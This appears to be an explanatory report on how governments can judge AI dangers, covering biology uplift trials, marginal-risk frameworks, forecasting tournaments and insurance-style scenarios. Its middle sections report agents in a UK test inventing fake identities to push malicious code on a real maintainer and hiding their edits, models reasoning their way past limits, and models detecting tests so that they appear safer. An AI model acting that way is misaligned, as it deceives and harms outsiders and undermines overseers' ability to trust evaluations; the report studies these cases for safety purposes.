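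The responses probably differed for reasons besides unclear attribution. The strike's victims lived in a country that the United States was at war with, and the Pentagon controls most of the evidence. Governments also often exempt the military from rules that they impose on companies. Two cases cannot show how much each reason mattered. But they show that the number of deaths is a poor guide to which AI incidents will lead to lawsuits and bills, and that a government that holds the records of an incident can delay a finding on whether AI caused it.

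## Tests and incident investigations as evidence of danger

Nobody has publicly established whether AI contributed to the deaths in the strike at Minab, even though the strike left evidence, most of which the Pentagon holds. Harms that have not happened leave no such evidence, so governments have to judge them from arguments and tests.

A danger can be speculative at first, then demonstrated, then observed. At first, people had only arguments that an AI agent would deceive anyone who stood in its way. Laboratory tests then showed models deceiving their overseers, and in July 2026 an agent in a British government test invented several identities to trick a real programmer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published the following month, says that such deception had until recently been "largely theoretical".

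Most tests cover only some of the steps that would lead to harm. To start an epidemic with a chatbot's help, an untrained person would have to get correct advice, understand it and then do skilled work by hand. A high score on a virology exam is evidence that a model can give correct advice, but not that a beginner could follow it.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without AI help on a harmful or dual-use task (one that could serve good or bad ends). The result may show a benefit as well as a danger. For example, a chatbot that teaches a beginner to grow cells might help a future vaccine researcher. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes useful gains in its definition of uplift.

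In one of the first such studies, the RAND Corporation's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. The chatbots of the time made no measurable difference to the risk. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating this result as conclusive. RAND had recruited only 15 groups of three people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and making a weapon takes much more than a written plan.

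The largest test in a real laboratory ran from June to August 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters. For eight weeks, participants worked without staff guidance on tasks that imitate parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic code. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished all three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

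In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve entirely on a computer. The problems came from eight sets, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were right far more often than those who could not.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
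| Finishing the three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Success 0.79 times as likely | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, estimated from all five tasks | | | Success 1.42 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Biology problems on a computer | About 5% | About 17% | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the groups would have tied. The effects that fit the data reasonably well, shown by the interval in the table, range from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

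The tasks also turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the forecasters and specialists in a companion survey were too optimistic as well. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

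Participants with AI did better on most of the less dramatic measures. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. The estimate of 1.42 in the table combines this sort of evidence across tasks. It deserves less weight than the main result because Hong and colleagues devised that analysis after the trial, when researchers have more freedom to find a pattern.

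The computer study also has problems. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little over threefold. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI, so Zhang and colleagues did not assign everyone at random. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

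*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The evidence fits that inference, but the comparison is loose because answering multiple-choice questions differs in many ways from working with living cells. It does support Turner's (2026) complaint, in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, that these evaluations are some way from estimating real-world risk. The studies therefore only partly demonstrate that AI can help a beginner make a biological weapon. AI can give the advice, but nobody has shown publicly that a beginner can use it to produce a weapon.

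### Why a reassuring result expires

Beginners who succeed at a task with this year's model will probably succeed with next year's too, unless the developer adds safeguards. A failure is evidence only about the models, tools and users of that year. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and they warn against using the results to estimate the worst that the most capable models could do.

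How long the result stays valid depends on why people failed. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to watch someone do the work. If tacit knowledge is the whole explanation, a chatbot that gives better written advice will not help much.

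But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, such as recommending unsuitable materials. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so at least part of the barrier has weakened since the trial. Only a new trial could show how many more beginners would now finish.

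GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months if possible and starting to design studies of experts, which will be harder to run. A trial of beginners would miss the danger from people with some university training, who may gain more from AI than beginners do because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers.

A null result is still useful evidence. Someone who answers every reassuring trial by saying that the next model will be different has stopped taking evidence into account. If beginners kept failing in well-run trials across several generations of models, it would be reasonable to conclude that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier, but one trial with nine successes is not enough to support that conclusion.

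### Marginal risk

Even if AI clearly helps people do something dangerous, releasing one more model may change little, because they could get the same help elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a framework on this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about models whose developers publish the weights, and they asked what such a model adds to the risk beyond existing tools, which they called its marginal risk. Their framework has six steps:

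1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection made a comparison of this kind for the threat of a beginner who wanted to make a dangerous virus. It used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, to represent the existing risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had five hours to write a plan using only Beam or only Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

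Existing defences, such as suppliers checking customers before selling them dangerous material, will stop a beginner with a good plan as readily whether the plan came from Beam or Kimi K3. The case for release therefore depends mainly on the fourth step, the evidence of added risk, which is thin. A small trial will usually find no significant difference even when there is one. A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to pay for a bigger trial, so it matters whether the developer must show that the added risk is small or critics must show that it is large.

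The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. After ten releases, success is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely, yet every developer could truthfully say its own model added only 10 per cent. To detect the total increase, someone would have to compare the latest model with the tools that existed before the first of the ten.

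Marginal risk is hardest to use for dangers that have no existing counterpart. Researchers can compare a criminal using a chatbot with one using a search engine, but they have no similar baseline for an AI agent that deceives people of its own accord. Computer worms have spread since the 1980s, but any tricks they use on people are ones a programmer wrote. The existing risk is therefore about zero, and any risk from the agent is entirely marginal. The framework allows for this in principle, but researchers have no comparison group from which to get the evidence that the fourth step requires, and a policymaker may wrongly conclude from the missing evidence that there is no marginal risk.

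A defender of the framework could reply that it at least stops people from treating whatever they can imagine as a proven threat. This helps when the concern is misuse by people, because researchers can test what other options those people have. Researchers need a different kind of test to assess what a model will do by itself.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right instructions or tools. A tendency evaluation tests whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity and nobody has asked it to. UK AISI calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem".

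Driving tests have the same difficulty. An examiner can tell in half an hour whether a driver can park, but to learn whether he speeds on empty roads, she would have to watch him secretly on many of them.

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real opportunities but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. A later model that misbehaved just as often in real opportunities but recognised 99 per cent of tests would appear ten times safer. In tests, newer models refused less often to help with safety research, but UK AISI said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated.

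A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may look safer than it is. If it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, it may look more dangerous than it is, because it may attack a target it would have spared had it believed the target was a real person. Evaluators therefore need to know which of these suspicions, if any, a model has.

### The UK AI Security Institute case

The British test in July 2026 began as a capability evaluation. The institute, UK AISI, wanted to know how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of protected data. To measure their full ability, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

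In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

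The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all runs within about an hour. The institute admitted that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The test itself contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond their limits. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this instruction had not seemed clearly necessary. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions do not explain all of the misbehavior.

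### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as characters in the exercise. If this was an honest misunderstanding, better information should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with no connection to the real internet.

An agent on a long task regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it does not run out of space. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements clarifying that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary, running it 25 times for each number of statements.

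| Information in the summary | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued the attack |
|---|---|
| All 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| All 16 clarifications and an explicit instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 |

Telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. Because Järviniemi and colleagues added the clarifications in growing, randomly chosen combinations, their results do not show the effect of any single one. The instruction not to attack was a cleaner test because it was the only difference between the two rows. It cut attacks sharply but not reliably. With only 25 runs, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The ban on attacking might also have worked better in the model's original instructions than in a summary.

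The model's answers to direct questions were much more reassuring than its behaviour. When Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the task and asked about the attack, Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it answered, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it carried on attacking when its summary contained the same information. Evaluators who only asked questions would have concluded that the model understood the limits and would respect them. Five other models showed a similar gap.

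Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as artificial. It often cited the project's file for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent of its answers it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every clearly invalid reason favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was artificial, and so favoured continuing the task. If the errors had been merely careless, some would presumably have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

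They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, even when the models relied on false conclusions to do so. They could not check this because they lacked details of the training. If they are right, supervising AI agents by reading their reasoning will be harder, since a monitor may accept the same bad excuse the model did.

The maintainer was simulated in the replay but was a real person in July, so a model that detected the simulation might attack more freely than it would in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues think this did not affect their main findings about Mythos 5, and the original attack on a real person supports this view. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model concludes it is in a simulation, because models have also mistaken real settings for simulations.

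### A wider test of eight models

To find out whether the July attack was a freak event, Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers tested whether the model would try to plant malicious code with anyone else.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
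|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
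| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried at least once, so the behaviour is not limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic's models. The two zeros at the bottom probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles that a more capable model with the same tendency might get past. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside the exercise, which is a better reason.

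Even so, Opus 5.5 may be less safe than its score suggests. In just 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Anthropic may have made its models better behaved, or the models may have become better at spotting this kind of test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may be safer than its figure suggests. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real.

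### From a test to ordinary use

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs in July, or 21 per cent. The AI tools that most people use should not be expected to do this nearly as often, because these agents were told to hack something, their task was very hard, and some runs had faulty instructions. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so one bad run may have led to several.

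The developers' filters were switched off during the incident, so it is evidence about the model rather than the product that customers get. The filters might have blocked the hacking task at the start, or they might have missed the attack if the agent's messages to the maintainer looked like an ordinary discussion of code. The replay and the wider test also ran without the filters, so they don't show which would have happened.

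UK AISI correctly stresses that these conditions do not reflect how developers release their most capable models to the public. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited customers, mainly for defensive security work, without the filters built into Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart. AI developers also run models without the usual filters inside their own companies, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. Testing the public product would be misleading about those settings, which a test with safeguards off matches fairly closely.

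### Why incident counts cannot give rates

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news stories. These collections are good for showing that a harm has happened at least once, which is enough to make it an observed danger. They are much less useful for showing how common the harm is or whether it is becoming more common.

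The number of incidents in a database is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that someone noticed and reported. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in one year and people report 5 per cent of them, which gives 50 reports. The next year only 800 occur, but the subject is in the news and people report 10 per cent. The database now shows 80 incidents, an increase of 60 per cent, although the true number has fallen by 20 per cent. Public alarm can therefore lead to more reports, which seem to justify the alarm even when fewer incidents occur.

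The record of known incidents depends on when and how well developers search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the break-in the company's first search missed happened in January 2026, and that staff came across the relevant records only in August, while preparing material for METR. A count by date of disclosure would show no break-ins in the first half of the year and a sudden rise in the summer, even though at least one had happened months before anyone was looking.

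Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how many times an incident could have occurred. Airline regulators can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights took off. Nobody publishes the number of hours that AI agents spend with access to the internet. Dividing Anthropic's four break-ins by the 481 million transcripts it searched would give a meaninglessly low rate, because the search deliberately included many transcripts in which the model could not reach an outside system.

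To measure a rate, researchers have to choose a set of runs before they know what happened in them and then check every one. UK AISI could report misbehaviour in 10 of 122 runs because it reviewed all 122. The figure is precise, but it applies only to tests very much like UK AISI's.

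## Forecasts and scenarios for dangers that have not happened

Tests can measure how often an AI model misbehaves today, but not the chance that some later system will kill millions of people. Governments therefore have to rely on judgement about speculative dangers. Researchers have tried to improve that judgement by scoring people's forecasts and by writing detailed scenarios of what could go wrong.

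### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants estimated the chance of disasters from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, so each group had a reason to try to change the other's mind.

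Neither side had much success. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the same institute's follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which includes extinction, the figures were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent. All these estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say in 2026.

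By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI among their subjects. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that then happened, while experts had given 24.6 per cent. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

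### Most forecasters expected too little

The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern when he scored 18 months of newer AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

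Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with AI models' actual scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Their one large error was on Cybench, which tests hacking. They expected a best score of 62 per cent, and the actual best was 82 per cent. Hacking was also the ability behind the attack on Hugging Face a few months later, so the forecasters' good average accuracy is only limited reassurance.

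These records are a good reason to doubt anyone who dismisses a danger on the grounds that AI will not be capable enough for decades, but they are much weaker evidence about whether capable AI will lead to catastrophe.

### Why skill at predicting progress is not enough

Rosenberg and colleagues' study found that people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree widely about how dangerous it will be. It brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were concerned about it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent in the concerned group. Yet by the end of the study, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group put it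 at 20 per cent, more than 150 times as high.

For AI to destroy humanity, it must become powerful, somebody must misuse it or it must develop harmful goals, safeguards must fail, and the resulting attack must reach almost everyone. A forecaster who excels at predicting the first step may have no special insight into the others.

Scoring can't easily reveal who has that insight. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, the two median forecasts of extinction from the 2022 tournament will score:

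- Experts: (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009
- Superforecasters: (0.0038 − 0)² = 0.00001

The difference in scores is less than 0.001. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.16, so one ordinary political question can affect a forecaster's ranking far more than the question about extinction. If 100 separate dangers each had a 3 per cent chance of happening, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none did, so a century without any of them would count heavily against the experts' figure. But human extinction is a single event, and nobody would survive to score the forecasts if it happened.

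AI forecasts of dangers that have not happened are as hard to check as human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now probably match superforecasters on a standard set of questions. These systems could make forecasting cheaper, but their record, like that of superforecasters, comes from questions with answers that people can check.

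Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, sceptics gave a median answer of 2450 and concerned participants gave 2045. Some sceptics thought extinction by 2100 unlikely partly because they expected the most dangerous systems to arrive later. If AI keeps advancing faster than they predicted, that reason will weaken, though their other reasons may still hold.

### Eight weeks of argument

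Critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that the superforecasters had not properly considered the case for AI risk. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put it above 10 per cent, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. They defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

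For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued in an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", meaning events that would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants then made forecasts about the most promising ones.

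This work barely narrowed the gap. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the lack of agreement. Such an outcome is not unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

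The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing every human is very hard, and that long theoretical arguments are often wrong. The concerned group noted that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent. The groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population or widespread misery. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be.

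### What would change their minds

The table gives each group's median estimates of how likely each event was to happen by 2030 and of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. Before considering any of these events, the sceptics put the risk at 0.10 per cent and the concerned group at 25 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
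|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
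| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |

A single disaster on the scale of the first row would be one of the worst industrial accidents in history, yet it would raise the sceptics' median only to 0.25 per cent. A finding by evaluators that AI could survive on its own would have a larger effect, raising their estimate tenfold. Whether evaluators would find this was also one of the best questions for reducing the disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

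A sceptic can have sensible reasons for moving so little. The first row includes $10 billion of damage without any deaths, which a computer worm might cause. Even 10,000 deaths are far fewer than 8 billion, and a disaster might lead governments to impose controls that make a later one less likely. Consistency also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot also think there is a 20 per cent chance of evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, because 20 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.2 per cent, twice their current estimate.

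The two rows about a pair of disasters give reason not to take any of these numbers too literally. Both rows describe the same events, a first disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by a second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. When the sceptics spent an hour on the question instead of ten minutes, their median answer was four times as high. The concerned group went from treating the disasters as bad news to treating them as good news, perhaps because some expected a strong response. Their individual answers to the longer version ranged from at most 6 per cent to at least 90 per cent.

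People who hope that a warning shot will settle the argument should also consider how often one would come in time. By Bayes' rule, the share of catastrophes that would follow a disaster like the one in the first row is

chance of the disaster × risk if it happens ÷ overall risk.

For the sceptics, this is 3% × 0.25% ÷ 0.10%, or 7.5%. For the concerned group, it is 17% × 32% ÷ 25%, or about 22%. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people. But it suggests that both groups thought a catastrophe, if it came, would probably not follow a disaster of that size before 2030, so the absence of such a disaster by then would give neither group much reason to worry less.

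The study asked whether, by 2030, a developer would disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", such as hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics put the chance at 5 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 30 per cent. This seems to have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI shut down the prototype that had led the attack on Hugging Face. A strict judge might object that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, and might want proof of what the prototype cost. If the event counts, the sceptics' own 2023 answers imply that they should double their estimate of the risk, to 0.20 per cent.

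Sceptics might still support action. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. People can therefore agree on a precaution without agreeing on the probability of harm, which is important if nobody can establish it.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

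The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk framework, think that nobody can. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A probability deserves weight in policy only if it rests on past frequencies, a well-tested theory or the judgement of people with proven skill.
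2. AI has never caused an extinction, and no past events are similar enough to supply a frequency.
3. Nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate the chance.
4. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting events of this kind.

It is hard to estimate the risk that AI will kill everyone by comparing it with past events, because the answer depends largely on which comparison is chosen. The risk looks tiny if AI is like earlier inventions, none of which killed everyone, but enormous if it is like the arrival of humans among large animals, many of which went extinct. No amount of data on either case will show which comparison is right.

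Something similar happens when people calculate the risk from its parts. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If it takes five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. A concerned participant answered that survival also requires many things to go right. If it depends on five safeguards, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and the result depends on how someone divides up the problem. The third premise was still largely true in 2026, but it may become less so as tests replace some of the guesses, for instance about whether a model can copy itself.

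Forecasts of extinction are hard to score, which supports the fourth premise. Good habits of thought may carry over from one subject to another, but superforecasters have built their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about two years, and they did badly on AI even over similar periods.

The first premise is the weakest. Governments often have to act without a well-founded probability. A defence ministry cannot look up how often a particular neighbour invades, but it still has to decide how many soldiers to keep. If it refuses to guess and keeps none, it has acted as though the chance of invasion were close to zero. Similarly, a government that ignores an unreliable estimate of AI risk can end up acting on a different estimate that is no better founded.

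*Big bang, low bar* argues that when the possible loss is enormous, even a small probability is reason enough to take a warning seriously, so someone who wants to dismiss it needs strong evidence that the probability is negligible. This argument doesn't require a precise estimate of the probability. The paper criticises the journal *Nature* for describing warnings about AI as fearmongering when leading scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had given them.

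On its own, that principle would commit governments to far too much. Anyone can invent a story in which some ordinary activity has a tiny chance of destroying the world, and if the imagined stakes are large enough, they outweigh any doubt about the story. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* suggests that, before acting on such a claim, people need to establish a well-supported minimum for its probability and a limit on the size of the stakes, and to look for rival claims that would deserve at least as much attention. AI passes the third test more easily than most imagined dangers because more specialists worry about it. It doesn't clearly pass the first, because a minimum probability needs the kind of support that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

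Suppose a rule would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 240,000 lives on average if the risk is 3 per cent and about 30,000 if it is 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither estimate is reliable enough for a government to decide exactly how much the rule may cost. But their argument is not a reason to ignore the risk, because unreliable estimates are no evidence that it is zero. They don't claim that it is, and they favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

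### Stories for insurers to price

Someone has to imagine a disaster before anyone can assign it a probability, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses this earlier step. It sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those known only to God. It also warns against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

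Their proposal borrows from insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the time, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in repeated rounds:

1. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
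2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely such an event is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for real events that have happened in the meantime.
4. The organisers combine everything into an overall estimate of the risk, publish it with the story, and begin again.

To add up the losses, they start with a standard tool called a compound Poisson process:

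X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. Disasters happen at random at a steady average rate, and a year without a disaster doesn't change the risk for the next year. The average loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss per disaster.

Suppose the underwriters have assessed two scenarios.

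| Scenario | Rate per year | Cost if it happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents disable a country's payment systems | 0.02 | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| AI helps to start a pandemic | 0.001 | $2 trillion | $2 billion |
| Both | 0.021 | | $3 billion |

The rarer scenario accounts for two thirds of the average loss. The chance that ten years pass with neither disaster is

e^(−0.021 × 10) = e^(−0.21) ≈ 0.81, or 81 per cent.

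An analyst who relies only on history estimates the rate of disasters by dividing the number of disasters by the number of years. After a decade without a disaster, the rate is 0 ÷ 10, so the estimated loss is zero, which is too low. After a decade with at least one disaster, the same method gives an estimate that is too high.

| What happened in ten years | Probability | Yearly loss estimated from history |
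|---|---|---|
| Neither disaster | 81% | $0 |
| One payment failure | 16% | $5 billion |
| One pandemic | 0.8% | $200 billion |
| More than one disaster | 2% | $10 billion or more |

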